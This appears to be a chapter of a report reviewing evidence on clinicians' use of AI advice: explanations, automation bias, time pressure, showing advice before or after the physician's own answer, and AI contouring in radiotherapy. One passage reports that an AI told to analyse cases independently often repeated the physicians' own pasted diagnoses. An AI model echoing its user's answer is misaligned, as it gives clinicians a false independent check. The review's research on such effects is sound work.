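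Bergomi and colleagues' study gives another reason to distrust preferences. Ten Italian clinicians judged predictions about patients with COVID-19 and saw three kinds of explanation for each patient. They liked SHAP best for its simplicity. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted 72% of the wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably debatable. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, which gave the clinicians reason to trust the later ones.

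In the simulation suite with the mannequin, Nagendran and colleagues tracked what the 19 physicians looked at, using glasses with one camera facing outwards and two recording their eyes. One screen showed the invented safe or unsafe recommendation together with four explanations: feature importance, similar training examples, predicted mortality, and the difference in expected total reward (Q) between possible doses. If explanations help physicians reject dangerous advice, physicians might be expected to study them more when they receive such advice.

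| Average number of gaze fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (95% confidence interval 593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) |
| Explanations | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) |

Physicians looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, and the researchers attribute nearly all of the increase to the recommendation itself. This is consistent with physicians recognising a bad dose from their own knowledge. The explanations did not clearly draw more attention, but the study lacked the power to detect a difference. With unsafe advice, fixations rose by 25% on the explanations and 37% on the whole screen, so it would be wrong to say that physicians ignored the explanations when they mattered.

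Physicians can look at an explanation without using it. They rated the training examples by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet they looked at that panel more than any other explanation, relative to its size. They may have found it interesting and then unhelpful, or it may have taken longer to work out. All four explanations appeared together, so the experiment cannot show what effect each would have had alone.

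### Explanations beside wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of treatment advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. They asked 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with it, and the advice was correct in eight of those 12 and wrong in four. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0), and clinicians received the score that the specialists had most often given the drug they chose.

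Every clinician saw advice in each of four formats in turn. The first had no explanation. The second had a placebo, a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, to test whether the mere presence of an explanation has an effect. The third listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction, which is called a feature-based explanation. The fourth gave specialists' prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

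| Average score (0.357 without advice) | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores overall, from 0.357 to 0.299, and none of the explanations restored them. Scores were lowest when the explanation listed features. They were significantly lower than scores without advice, but not clearly lower than scores for wrong advice with no explanation, because those two confidence intervals overlap widely. Listing features does not appear to have protected the clinicians, and it may have lowered their scores further. Scores fell least when the explanation gave prescribing rules, possibly because a psychiatrist can notice when the recommended drug conflicts with a rule, but this difference could also be due to chance.

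The clinicians noticed little of this. Their confidence in their choices was almost the same with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. When the advice was wrong, they rated the feature-based version most helpful, although the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance.

The clinicians in the experiment also relied far too little on the advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation, but they scored 0.356 with the advice, about the same as without it. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn that the advice was usually good. An explanation that helped them recognise correct advice could have raised their scores considerably, but none raised them significantly.

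In a 2023 *JAMA* experiment, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether explanations expose a biased diagnostic model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to receive AI predictions with image-based explanations (226) or without explanations (231). The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one.

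AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results. Clinicians were right in 73% of assessments without AI.

| Accuracy (73% without AI) | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations reduced that loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, so they may have had no reason to treat a strange explanation as a sign of a fault. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour concluded only that developers still need to build better explanation tools.

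Physicians appear to have done much better in Xu's study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Besides the laypeople, it tested 153 primary care physicians, also on diagnosis. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's suggestion came alone, with a heat map, with similar images or with LLM text, and was right about 79% of the time. AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses by an average of 21.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 11.5%. Wrong suggestions made almost no difference to accuracy, whatever the explanation.

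News reports took this as proof of resilience. Zewe wrote in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. But physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. About 38 physicians saw each of the four versions of the advice, and each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions, or roughly 96 for each version. If they would have been right about 11.5% of those photographs unaided, only 11 correct answers were at risk for each version. Accuracy also doesn't fall when a physician abandons her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis, although she has followed bad advice. Counting how often physicians typed the AI's wrong answer would be a better test.

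Medical students given the same task deferred more than the physicians did, so knowledge probably offers some protection. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggested that this is because an expert can judge an explanation against what they already know, while someone less experienced may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

Zewe also reports that clinicians' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with LLM text, but Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not significant. LLM text did appear to help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist. However, part of the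 improvement may be an artefact, because the accuracy of physicians who get nearly everything wrong varies too little to correlate strongly with their confidence.

The strongest benefit from LLM explanations appeared in a trial with 101 American radiologists, which also tested diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 real cases with scans. Those who saw the LLM's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without an LLM, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

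The figures on wrong advice in Spitzer and colleagues' study don't support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. When the diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with the reasoning and 30.6% of those that came without it. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because the LLM was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. When all the versions were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did worst, although it was supposed to make radiologists consider alternatives. They followed its first suggestion 80% of the time when the suggestion and its justification were both wrong.

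Other diagnostic studies have found that explanations improve accuracy only slightly on average, or not at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when a heat map accompanied the AI's prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists were significantly more accurate, by 2.8 percentage points, when the AI gave explanations than when it did not.

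### What a physician can check for herself

The melanoma result suggests one reason some explanations may work better than others. The system in the 2023 melanoma paper identifies a warning sign and outlines the part of the lesion where it found the sign. A dermatologist can look at the outlined area and catch the error if the sign isn't there. The physician deciding about a blood thinner can do something similar whenever an explanation includes a fact she can check without the program.

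Counterfactuals and dated inputs give the physician facts about the patient. If the program states that a kidney function below 50 would have changed the dose, she knows to repeat the kidney function test, and the laboratory result doesn't depend on the program. She can also compare the threshold of 50 with the one in the drug's official prescribing information. A counterfactual about something she cannot measure again, such as the patient's age, is much less helpful.

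Trial evidence and prescribing rules give a physician facts about medicine. She can check whether the trial exists, which matters if an LLM cited it, and whether it included people in their eighties with poor kidney function. This takes longer than repeating a blood test, but she can use the answer for her next patient too. Physicians seem to care about the quality of such evidence. The 86 doctors in Nagendran's study rated randomised trials as more important than observational studies in deciding whether they would use an AI system, though the difference was small (3.33 versus 3.01 out of 5).

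A physician can partly check a recommendation against similar past patients. If she can open their records, she may find that most of the 38 who took the full dose were well enough to live at home. But she still cannot tell what would have happened to them on the reduced dose.

She cannot check predicted outcomes or their uncertainty at the bedside, because a man who does not bleed could have had a risk of 2.5% or 10%. Over time, her hospital can check them against what happens to similar patients. Among 200 such patients on the full dose, it should expect about five extra serious bleeds, and 15 would show that something was wrong. Once someone has tested the predicted outcomes, they are still worth displaying because they help the man weigh his risk of a stroke against his risk of a bleed, which a list of contributions would not help him do.

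The contributions themselves give the physician the least to check. No measurement would show her that +12 for age should have been +5, so she can only judge whether the figure is plausible. The list does help in one situation, when an input that should matter, such as kidney function, contributes little. She then has a reason to check that input's value.

When an LLM writes the explanation, the physician has to pick out the claims she can check. One such claim is "His kidneys are working well enough," which a new blood test could show to be false. If the explanation is only that the full dose is appropriate given the patient's overall profile, she has nothing to check, however well it reads.

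No explanation can give her information the program doesn't have, such as the man's unwillingness to put up with nosebleeds.

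## Time, and the order in which advice appears

A physician can expose a bad recommendation by repeating a kidney test, looking up a trial or asking a patient about nosebleeds, but each takes time. A physician who knows enough to catch an error may still miss it because the next patient is waiting. A physician who reads the advice before thinking about the case may also never form her own view to compare it with.

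### Minutes per check

Checking a recommendation properly takes five steps. In an invented clinic, they take these times on average.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Form her own view of the treatment | 30 |
| Read the advice | 10 |
| Find any discrepancy between the two | 5 |
| Seek evidence, such as a laboratory result or the patient's account | 180 |
| Decide | 15 |

The physician sees 20 patients for 20 minutes each, and the program makes three recommendations per patient. A full check of one recommendation takes four minutes, so checking all three would take 12 minutes and leave eight for the examination, the conversation and the notes. Across all 20 patients, the checks would take four hours.

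She can save time by seeking evidence only when her answer differs from the program's. The first three steps then take 45 minutes over the day. If she disagrees with 12 recommendations, the last two steps take another 39 minutes, for a total of 84. But she will never look into a mistake that she and the program share. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Rosenbacke on predicting recurrent ear infections, in which almost no physician revised a wrong answer after the AI had given the same one. These shared mistakes made up two-thirds of all the errors.

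She may not have even 84 minutes. If she can spare 40 and divides them equally, each recommendation gets 40 seconds. She would run out of time before she finished comparing the advice with her own view, and she would never reach the evidence. She would do better to spend the full four minutes on each of ten recommendations, perhaps the doses of insulin and blood thinners, and accept the other 50 on trust. Nobody could follow a hospital policy of reviewing every recommendation on such a day, and the policy would hide the fact that someone has to choose which ten to check.

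She could also skip the first step, forming a view, and read all 60 recommendations asking only whether anything looks odd. That takes 15 minutes, which leaves time to seek evidence on seven of them. But the full dose of blood thinner for the 84-year-old did not look odd, so she could miss it this way. Forming a view was part of her job before the program arrived, and if the hospital bought the program to save time, she will probably drop this step.

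### Ten seconds per image

Few experiments have tested physicians using medical AI under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. This is a diagnostic task, but the estimate can affect treatment, because genetic tests that guide the choice of cancer drugs need enough tumour in the sample. If a pathologist overestimates the tumour cells in a sample that has too few, the test may miss a mutation without anyone suspecting it.

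Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest, so the researchers did not have to plant errors. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

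| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers given up for the AI's wrong answer | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown made the experts slightly less accurate when they worked without the AI, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. When they worked with the AI, the difference was half a point and could be due to chance. The AI may have offset some of the effect of the time pressure, but a direct test of this was not significant either. Because the countdown fixed the time, the experiment can't show whether the AI made anyone faster.

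Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of all estimates, with or without the countdown. Those estimates include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate was higher where the mistake was possible. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts sometimes give different answers when they judge the same image twice. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how often this happened.

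The experts moved only 67 of 560 estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 were correct and 38 were wrong, so they made the experts slightly worse at judging whether a sample was fit for testing, even though the AI improved the average estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the wrong answers were further from the truth under the countdown. This evidence is weak because there were only 19 such answers in each condition, they varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

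The increase in reliance was significant, but the measure behind it is open to question. It is a version of the weight of advice that ignores direction:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|).

If an expert first estimates 30%, the AI says 50% and the expert ends at 20%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but this measure gives 0.25. An expert's estimates of the same image may vary more when hurried, which would raise the measure even if the AI had no extra influence. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter report of the experiment, notes that some earlier experiments found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less.

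They also point out that in practice time pressure comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each. The task also differs from prescribing because an expert estimating from a picture has no laboratory result to open and no patient to ask. The countdown therefore could not make her skip the search for evidence, which is probably the first thing a hurried prescriber would skip.

### Advice first, physician first, or advice on request

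A program can show its advice together with the case, after the physician has answered, or only when she asks for it. Showing the advice with the case is quick and may draw her attention to something she would have missed. If she answers first, she has her own view to compare with the advice. Showing advice only on request takes none of her time when she doesn't need it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared giving physicians AI advice before they assessed a case with giving it afterwards. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. The researchers scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses,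 the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's advice first, and 82% when they answered on their own first and again after seeing the advice. The difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) was not significant, though the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. Physicians scored 75% without AI, based on the second group's initial answers, so part of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case twice.

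Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps than the physician-first group. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial does not report separately how physicians did when the AI was wrong. Advice could do harm, though. In the physician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after the advice in 12 cases and rose in 52.

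*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) looks at right and wrong AI advice separately. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The table gives their accuracy on the findings where experts were expected to disagree least.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 96% | 62% |
| Physician first | 94% | 66% |

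Advice first gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, advice first gives the better average when

2(1 − e) > 4e, or e < 1/3.

The AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings, so advice first should be more accurate on average. It was, by one percentage point, but the difference was not statistically significant. If accepting wrong advice did five times as much harm as missing the benefit of correct advice, the limit above which the AI's error rate favours physician first would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. The accuracy figures are too uncertain to make these limits reliable, but the calculation shows why experiments with a good AI will tend to favour advice first, even if physician first protects better against the AI's errors.

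Error rates do not explain every disagreement between studies. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed most accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, and least accurately without AI. Physicians who answered first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also had to think aloud, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would in a clinic. By contrast, the analysis of 52 studies described earlier found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together.

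The best order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Answering before they saw the AI's advice helped them in cases of medium difficulty but could make them worse in hard ones, where the researchers think being contradicted after answering threatened their standing as experts. Seeing the advice first caused less resistance but risked automation bias in simple cases. A hospital can't easily choose the order by difficulty, because someone would have to know how hard a case is before it is diagnosed.

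There is less evidence on advice that physicians have to request. Fogliato and colleagues summarise research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people think before they accept its output. Methods include giving advice only on request and making the user wait for it. These methods improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but slowed decisions. Much of this research used laypeople, who may respond differently from physicians.

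In the Pakistani trials of automation bias, physicians who chose not to consult the LLM avoided its errors but also lost its help. The main weakness of advice on request is that a physician asks for it when she feels unsure, so nothing prompts her to ask when she is confident but wrong, or when she has forgotten to ask the patient about a herbal remedy.

### How a first answer holds the physician, or the AI

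Giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects a physician's independence because she has to examine the case without the advice directing her attention. But once she has answered, changing her mind means reopening finished work and admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more if things went badly, even though reversing had improved their results overall.

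The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% in the advice-first group. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 9% and 22%. It seems that they dismissed the disagreement, whereas the advice-first group treated it as a reason for doubt.

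Physicians deciding about treatment held to their first answers much less firmly in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 420 American primary care physicians a written case of a 33-year-old woman and randomised three things in turn: whether she had symptoms of depression or ADHD, whether the description of the AI was short or long, and whether the AI recommended for or against an antidepressant or a referral for an ADHD assessment. Every physician judged whether she was a good candidate for the antidepressant or referral before seeing the advice. The study therefore measures how often physicians departed from their first judgement, but can't compare giving advice before and after that judgement.

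| Physicians who changed their decision | AI advised against | AI advised in favour |
|---|---|---|
| First judged her not a good candidate | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| First judged her a good candidate | 21.6% | 4.6% |

Two-thirds of the physicians who initially decided against treatment or referral switched when the AI recommended it. Only 27% of that group said they would have decided differently without the AI, so physicians may be poor judges of how much it influences them.

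Some of the switching had another cause, since 18% of the physicians who began against treatment also changed their answer when the AI agreed with them. Physicians first rated how strongly they agreed that the woman was a good candidate for treatment, but their final answer had to be yes or no, so a doctor with mild doubts could appear to change their mind.

Advice in favour of acting influenced physicians more than advice against it. This may be because doctors prefer to act, but the AI also expressed more certainty when it recommended action, and the study cannot separate these two explanations. It also cannot show whether the changes in physicians' decisions were mistakes, because the cases had no established right answer.

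The radiologists had already worked through 33 findings in an area they knew well, and most of the AI's objections concerned one detail among many. Ryan's physicians had made a single judgement outside their specialty, and the final question invited them to consider the AI's result. In Everett's trial, the software listed the disagreements and physicians had to revise or keep their answers, which may be why many changed something. How firmly physicians hold to a first answer seems to depend on their expertise and on how clearly the software presents the disagreement.

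A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. In Everett's trial, physicians pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently before considering those answers, but in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. In matched cases where the AI had not seen a physician's answers, the figure was 3%. Developers could prevent this by giving the AI only the case and adding the physician's answers after the AI has recorded its own.

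### Requiring an answer before the advice

A hospital could require physicians to enter a dose, and possibly a reason for it, before the program shows its recommendation. This doesn't require another system to judge the advice, as the traffic light for wrong advice does. It also records what the physician would have done alone, so the hospital can measure how much physicians rely on the program.

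It is uncertain whether assessing a case before seeing the advice helps physicians. In Everett's trial, physicians wrote down evidence for and against each diagnosis, and those who did so before seeing the advice scored no better than those who did so afterwards. The best argument for requiring physicians to assess the case first is that it may help them reject wrong advice. The dog X-ray study and *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* suggest that it does, but nobody has shown this for doses or prescriptions.

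The added time is also uncertain. The radiologists spent just over three minutes per image on average in either order. Everett's physicians took 631 seconds per case when they saw the advice first and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant, although removing people from only one group makes the comparison less fair. For a physician who sees 20 patients a day, an extra 92 seconds each adds about half an hour.

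Users may dislike answering before they see the AI's advice. On a seven-point scale, radiologists who answered first gave the AI 2.5 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 in the advice-first group, although both groups spent about the same time. They also found it useful for fewer images (17%, compared with 36%) and were less willing to use it at work, but these two differences could be due to chance. In Everett's physician-first group, by contrast, 98% enjoyed working with the system and 95% would use it in their jobs. These physicians had volunteered for a study of AI and probably liked it already, but their answers suggest that physicians will tolerate answering first when the software does something useful with their answer.

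Requiring physicians to type their own view before the advice appears makes most sense where an error would be serious and the physician knows enough to have a worthwhile view. In the invented clinic, forming a view takes 30 seconds, so requiring one for the ten riskiest recommendations would take five minutes, plus typing. Requiring one for all 60 would take half an hour, plus typing, leaving a physician who has 40 minutes to spare little time to seek evidence. She might also start typing anything just to see the advice.

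Alternatively, Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the advice first and asking for written reasons only when the physician disagrees with the AI about something critical. This would save time, but it would make rejecting advice more work than accepting it, which would give a hurried physician one more reason to accept. If she has to give her reasons before seeing the advice, she does the same work whether or not she follows it.

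## Radiotherapy

Radiotherapy destroys cancer cells with radiation, which a machine usually delivers from outside the body in a series of sessions called fractions. AI can now do much of the preparation. The physician often starts with an outline or plan proposed by the AI, and her task is to correct it.

### From scan to treatment

To prepare for radiotherapy, staff first outline, or contour, the target and the organs at risk on each slice of a CT scan. The target is the tumour and nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells, and the organs at risk are those such as the bowel or spinal cord. A planner then chooses the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams so that the target receives the prescribed dose, measured in gray (Gy), and the organs at risk receive as little as possible. The physician reviews the plan and approves it or sends it back. During treatment, staff may adapt the plan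 because an organ has moved or the tumour is responding better or worse than expected.

| Step | What AI may propose | What the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring | Outlines of organs and some targets | Each outline on top of the scan |
| Planning | Beam settings and the resulting dose | The dose on top of the scan, and graphs of the dose to each organ |
| Plan review | A forecast of how changing an outline would alter the dose | Whether the plan meets its dose limits, if the outlines are right |
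| Adaptation | New outlines for the day's anatomy, or a new dose for the remaining fractions | A new scan or test results, and sometimes predicted benefits and harms |

The usual summary of a plan is the dose–volume histogram, a graph of how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that the histogram reduces the three-dimensional dose pattern to a curve for each structure. The curve doesn't show which part of the organ gets the highest dose, and it covers only the tissue inside the organ's outline.

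Suppose a man's rectum has a volume of 60 cubic centimetres, but the AI's outline leaves out 10 cubic centimetres beside the target. The plan gives at least 60 Gy to 10 of the 50 cubic centimetres inside the outline and to all 10 outside it. The graph shows 20% of the rectum receiving at least 60 Gy, which is under a limit of 25%, but the true figure is 20 out of 60, or 33%. A physician who reviews only the graph will approve the plan, although she could have seen the mistake on the scan.

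### Correcting an outline

Bladder cancer is hard to outline because the bladder changes shape as it fills. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at the start of each session. While the patient waits on the treatment table, software updates the outlines to fit the new scan, and someone then has to correct them quickly.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026), Guberina, Khouya and colleagues tested how well physicians correct target outlines, including some made with AI. They chose parts of the target where the outline differed by more than 5 millimetres from one scan to the next. Thirteen physicians corrected a plain copy of the earlier outline and the outlines from two algorithms, which had reshaped the earlier outline using AI contours of the surrounding organs. The researchers then measured the average distance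 between each corrected outline and a reference.

In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started out worse was still worse after a physician had corrected it. If physicians had removed the errors completely, it would have stayed worse only about half the time. On average they corrected between 16% and 50% of the error, and some physicians corrected significantly more than others.

If a physician corrects a share c of an error of e millimetres, the error that remains is

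(1 − c)e.

Suppose one algorithm's outline is off by 10 millimetres and another's by 6, and a physician corrects a third of each error. The remaining errors are 6.7 and 4 millimetres. To get the worse outline down to 4 millimetres, she would have to correct 60% of its error, which is more than the highest average in the study. A department that relies on its physicians to make up for a poor algorithm will therefore probably get poorer outlines.

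The physicians may have stayed close to the starting outline because it anchored them, or because they couldn't see the edge of the target clearly on the new scan. Excessive trust in AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since one of the starting outlines was copied rather than generated by AI. Nobody drew the target from scratch, so the study doesn't show whether physicians would have been more accurate without an outline to correct.

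*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compares outlines that oncologists drew by hand with outlines they made by correcting the AI's work, for the same 25 patients. The table gives one oncologist's average overlap with a reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | AI alone | AI, corrected | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
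| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

This oncologist improved the AI's poor outlines, but not to the standard of the hand-drawn ones. Correcting outlines that were already good did no harm. The gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 are smaller than the variation between patients, so they are only weak evidence that starting from the AI's outline did harm. Any harm would also have to be weighed against the time that automatic contouring saves, which Baroudi and colleagues report as 20% to 40% of total contouring time.

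Partial correction matters most when the AI makes the same mistake every time. *Artificial intelligence-generated targets and inter-observer variation in online adaptive radiotherapy* (Åström, Sibolt and colleagues, 2024) reports such a mistake in bladder treatment. The AI consistently drew the target too small, and staff had to enlarge the outline to make sure the radiation covered the target. If an outline falls 5 millimetres short at the same edge every day and staff correct half of that, the edge is still 2.5 millimetres short every day. Errors in random directions would partly cancel out over the course of treatment.

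### Errors that have become familiar

A reviewer is likely to notice an outline that suddenly includes part of the wrong organ, but she may miss one that stops a few millimetres short if the same error has appeared in every patient for a year.

An abstract for the 2026 congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026) describes a test of whether regular users of an AI model could judge its organ outlines as experts did. Experts sorted the model's outlines of 13 organs into four categories: the AI was right and local practice should change, the AI made a systematic error, the AI made a gross random error, or the outline needed only minor changes. Ten users, a mix of radiation therapists and radiation oncologists, then sorted ten outlines each. They chose the experts' category 57% of the time, and recognised 65% of the gross random errors but only 50% of the systematic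 ones.

The users also reported systematic errors in 21% of the outlines that had none (a specificity of 79%). If 20 outlines in 100 had a systematic error, users like these would identify ten of them and wrongly flag about 17 of the other 80. The researchers suggest that users had grown complacent, or that newer users had no memory of how the organs looked when people outlined them by hand.

Teaching staff about a tool's known errors may help them recognise those errors. The hospitals had already taught staff about known errors in certain organs, including the spinal cord, for which users recognised 83% of systematic errors. They recognised 17% for the parotid, a salivary gland that the teaching had not covered. Evidence on teaching people the faults of a particular tool, rather than warning them about AI in general, is rare.

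It is also very weak evidence. The users gave 100 ratings across 13 organs, an average of fewer than eight per organ, so 83% and 17% may well be five out of six and one out of six. With numbers that small, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 8% of the time. Nobody randomised the teaching, and errors in the spinal cord may be easier to see. A better test would be to teach half of the users about the parotid and see whether they did better than the rest.

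Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues looked for complacency in everyday work in *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, a pilot study at a cancer centre in Cyprus. For more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024, software compared the AI's outlines of organs with the final versions edited by four radiographers. They measured agreement with the surface Dice coefficient, roughly the share of the two surfaces that coincide, so a value of 1 means the radiographers changed nothing.

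Staff edited 13 of 14 structures less than when the centre first tested the system. For the brain, only one of the four radiographers still corrected as much as before. The researchers showed staff these results in July 2024, and over the next ten days one radiographer's average fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which means far more editing.

Automation bias would reduce editing, but editing would also fall if staff had learned which corrections were pointless, or if the first testers had been unusually fussy. Similarly, the radiographer who began editing more may have been catching real errors or changing good outlines because someone was watching. To find out, the centre would need experts to redraw a sample of organs without seeing the AI's version. It could use the record of edits to choose which organs and which staff to sample, and keeping that record takes little effort because the hospital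 already has both the AI's outline and the edited one.

### Errors that change the dose

An error in an outline harms the patient only if it changes the radiation he receives. A kidney outline that is 3 millimetres off on the side away from the beams may not affect the dose. The same error in outlining a spinal cord close to a tumour could matter a great deal, because the dose there may fall steeply over a few millimetres. Baroudi and colleagues report that 78% of studies found little or no difference in dose between plans based on automatic and manual outlines. A reviewer with limited time should therefore concentrate on the errors that affect the dose, if she can identify them.

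In *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025) made 54 changes to the target outlines of 14 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and calculated a treatment plan for each change. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists looked at the altered outlines and predicted whether the dose to nearby organs would be better, worse or unchanged.

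The experts judged 46% of the harmless changes to be harmful. No expert recognised any of the four changes that reduced the dose to the organs. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 to 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Assuming that a change is harmful is sensible when a mistake could damage a patient's brainstem, but it wastes time that the reviewer could spend on errors that matter.

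These results are a problem for the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the main British advice on the subject. It recommends editing outlines manually only where the change would affect the treatment plan, and concentrating on places where an outline meets a steep fall in dose. Willmann's seven experts would often have misjudged which edits would affect the plan.

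The guidance also calls for reviewers to check every structure on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the target and the organs closest to it. According to the guidance, the smooth edges and plausible shapes of AI outlines make their errors hard to spot, and these errors differ from human ones. The AI may leave out bowel that contains gas, end the spinal cord outline at the wrong level, skip a slice, or fail on a patient with a metal hip or a horseshoe-shaped kidney.

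Such a check is slow. If eight organs each appear on 50 slices, checking them in one plane at two seconds per outline per slice takes more than 13 minutes, and the other two planes still need checking. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore wants hospitals to protect time for reviewing outlines. The same rules apply in online adaptive treatment, where much less time is available.

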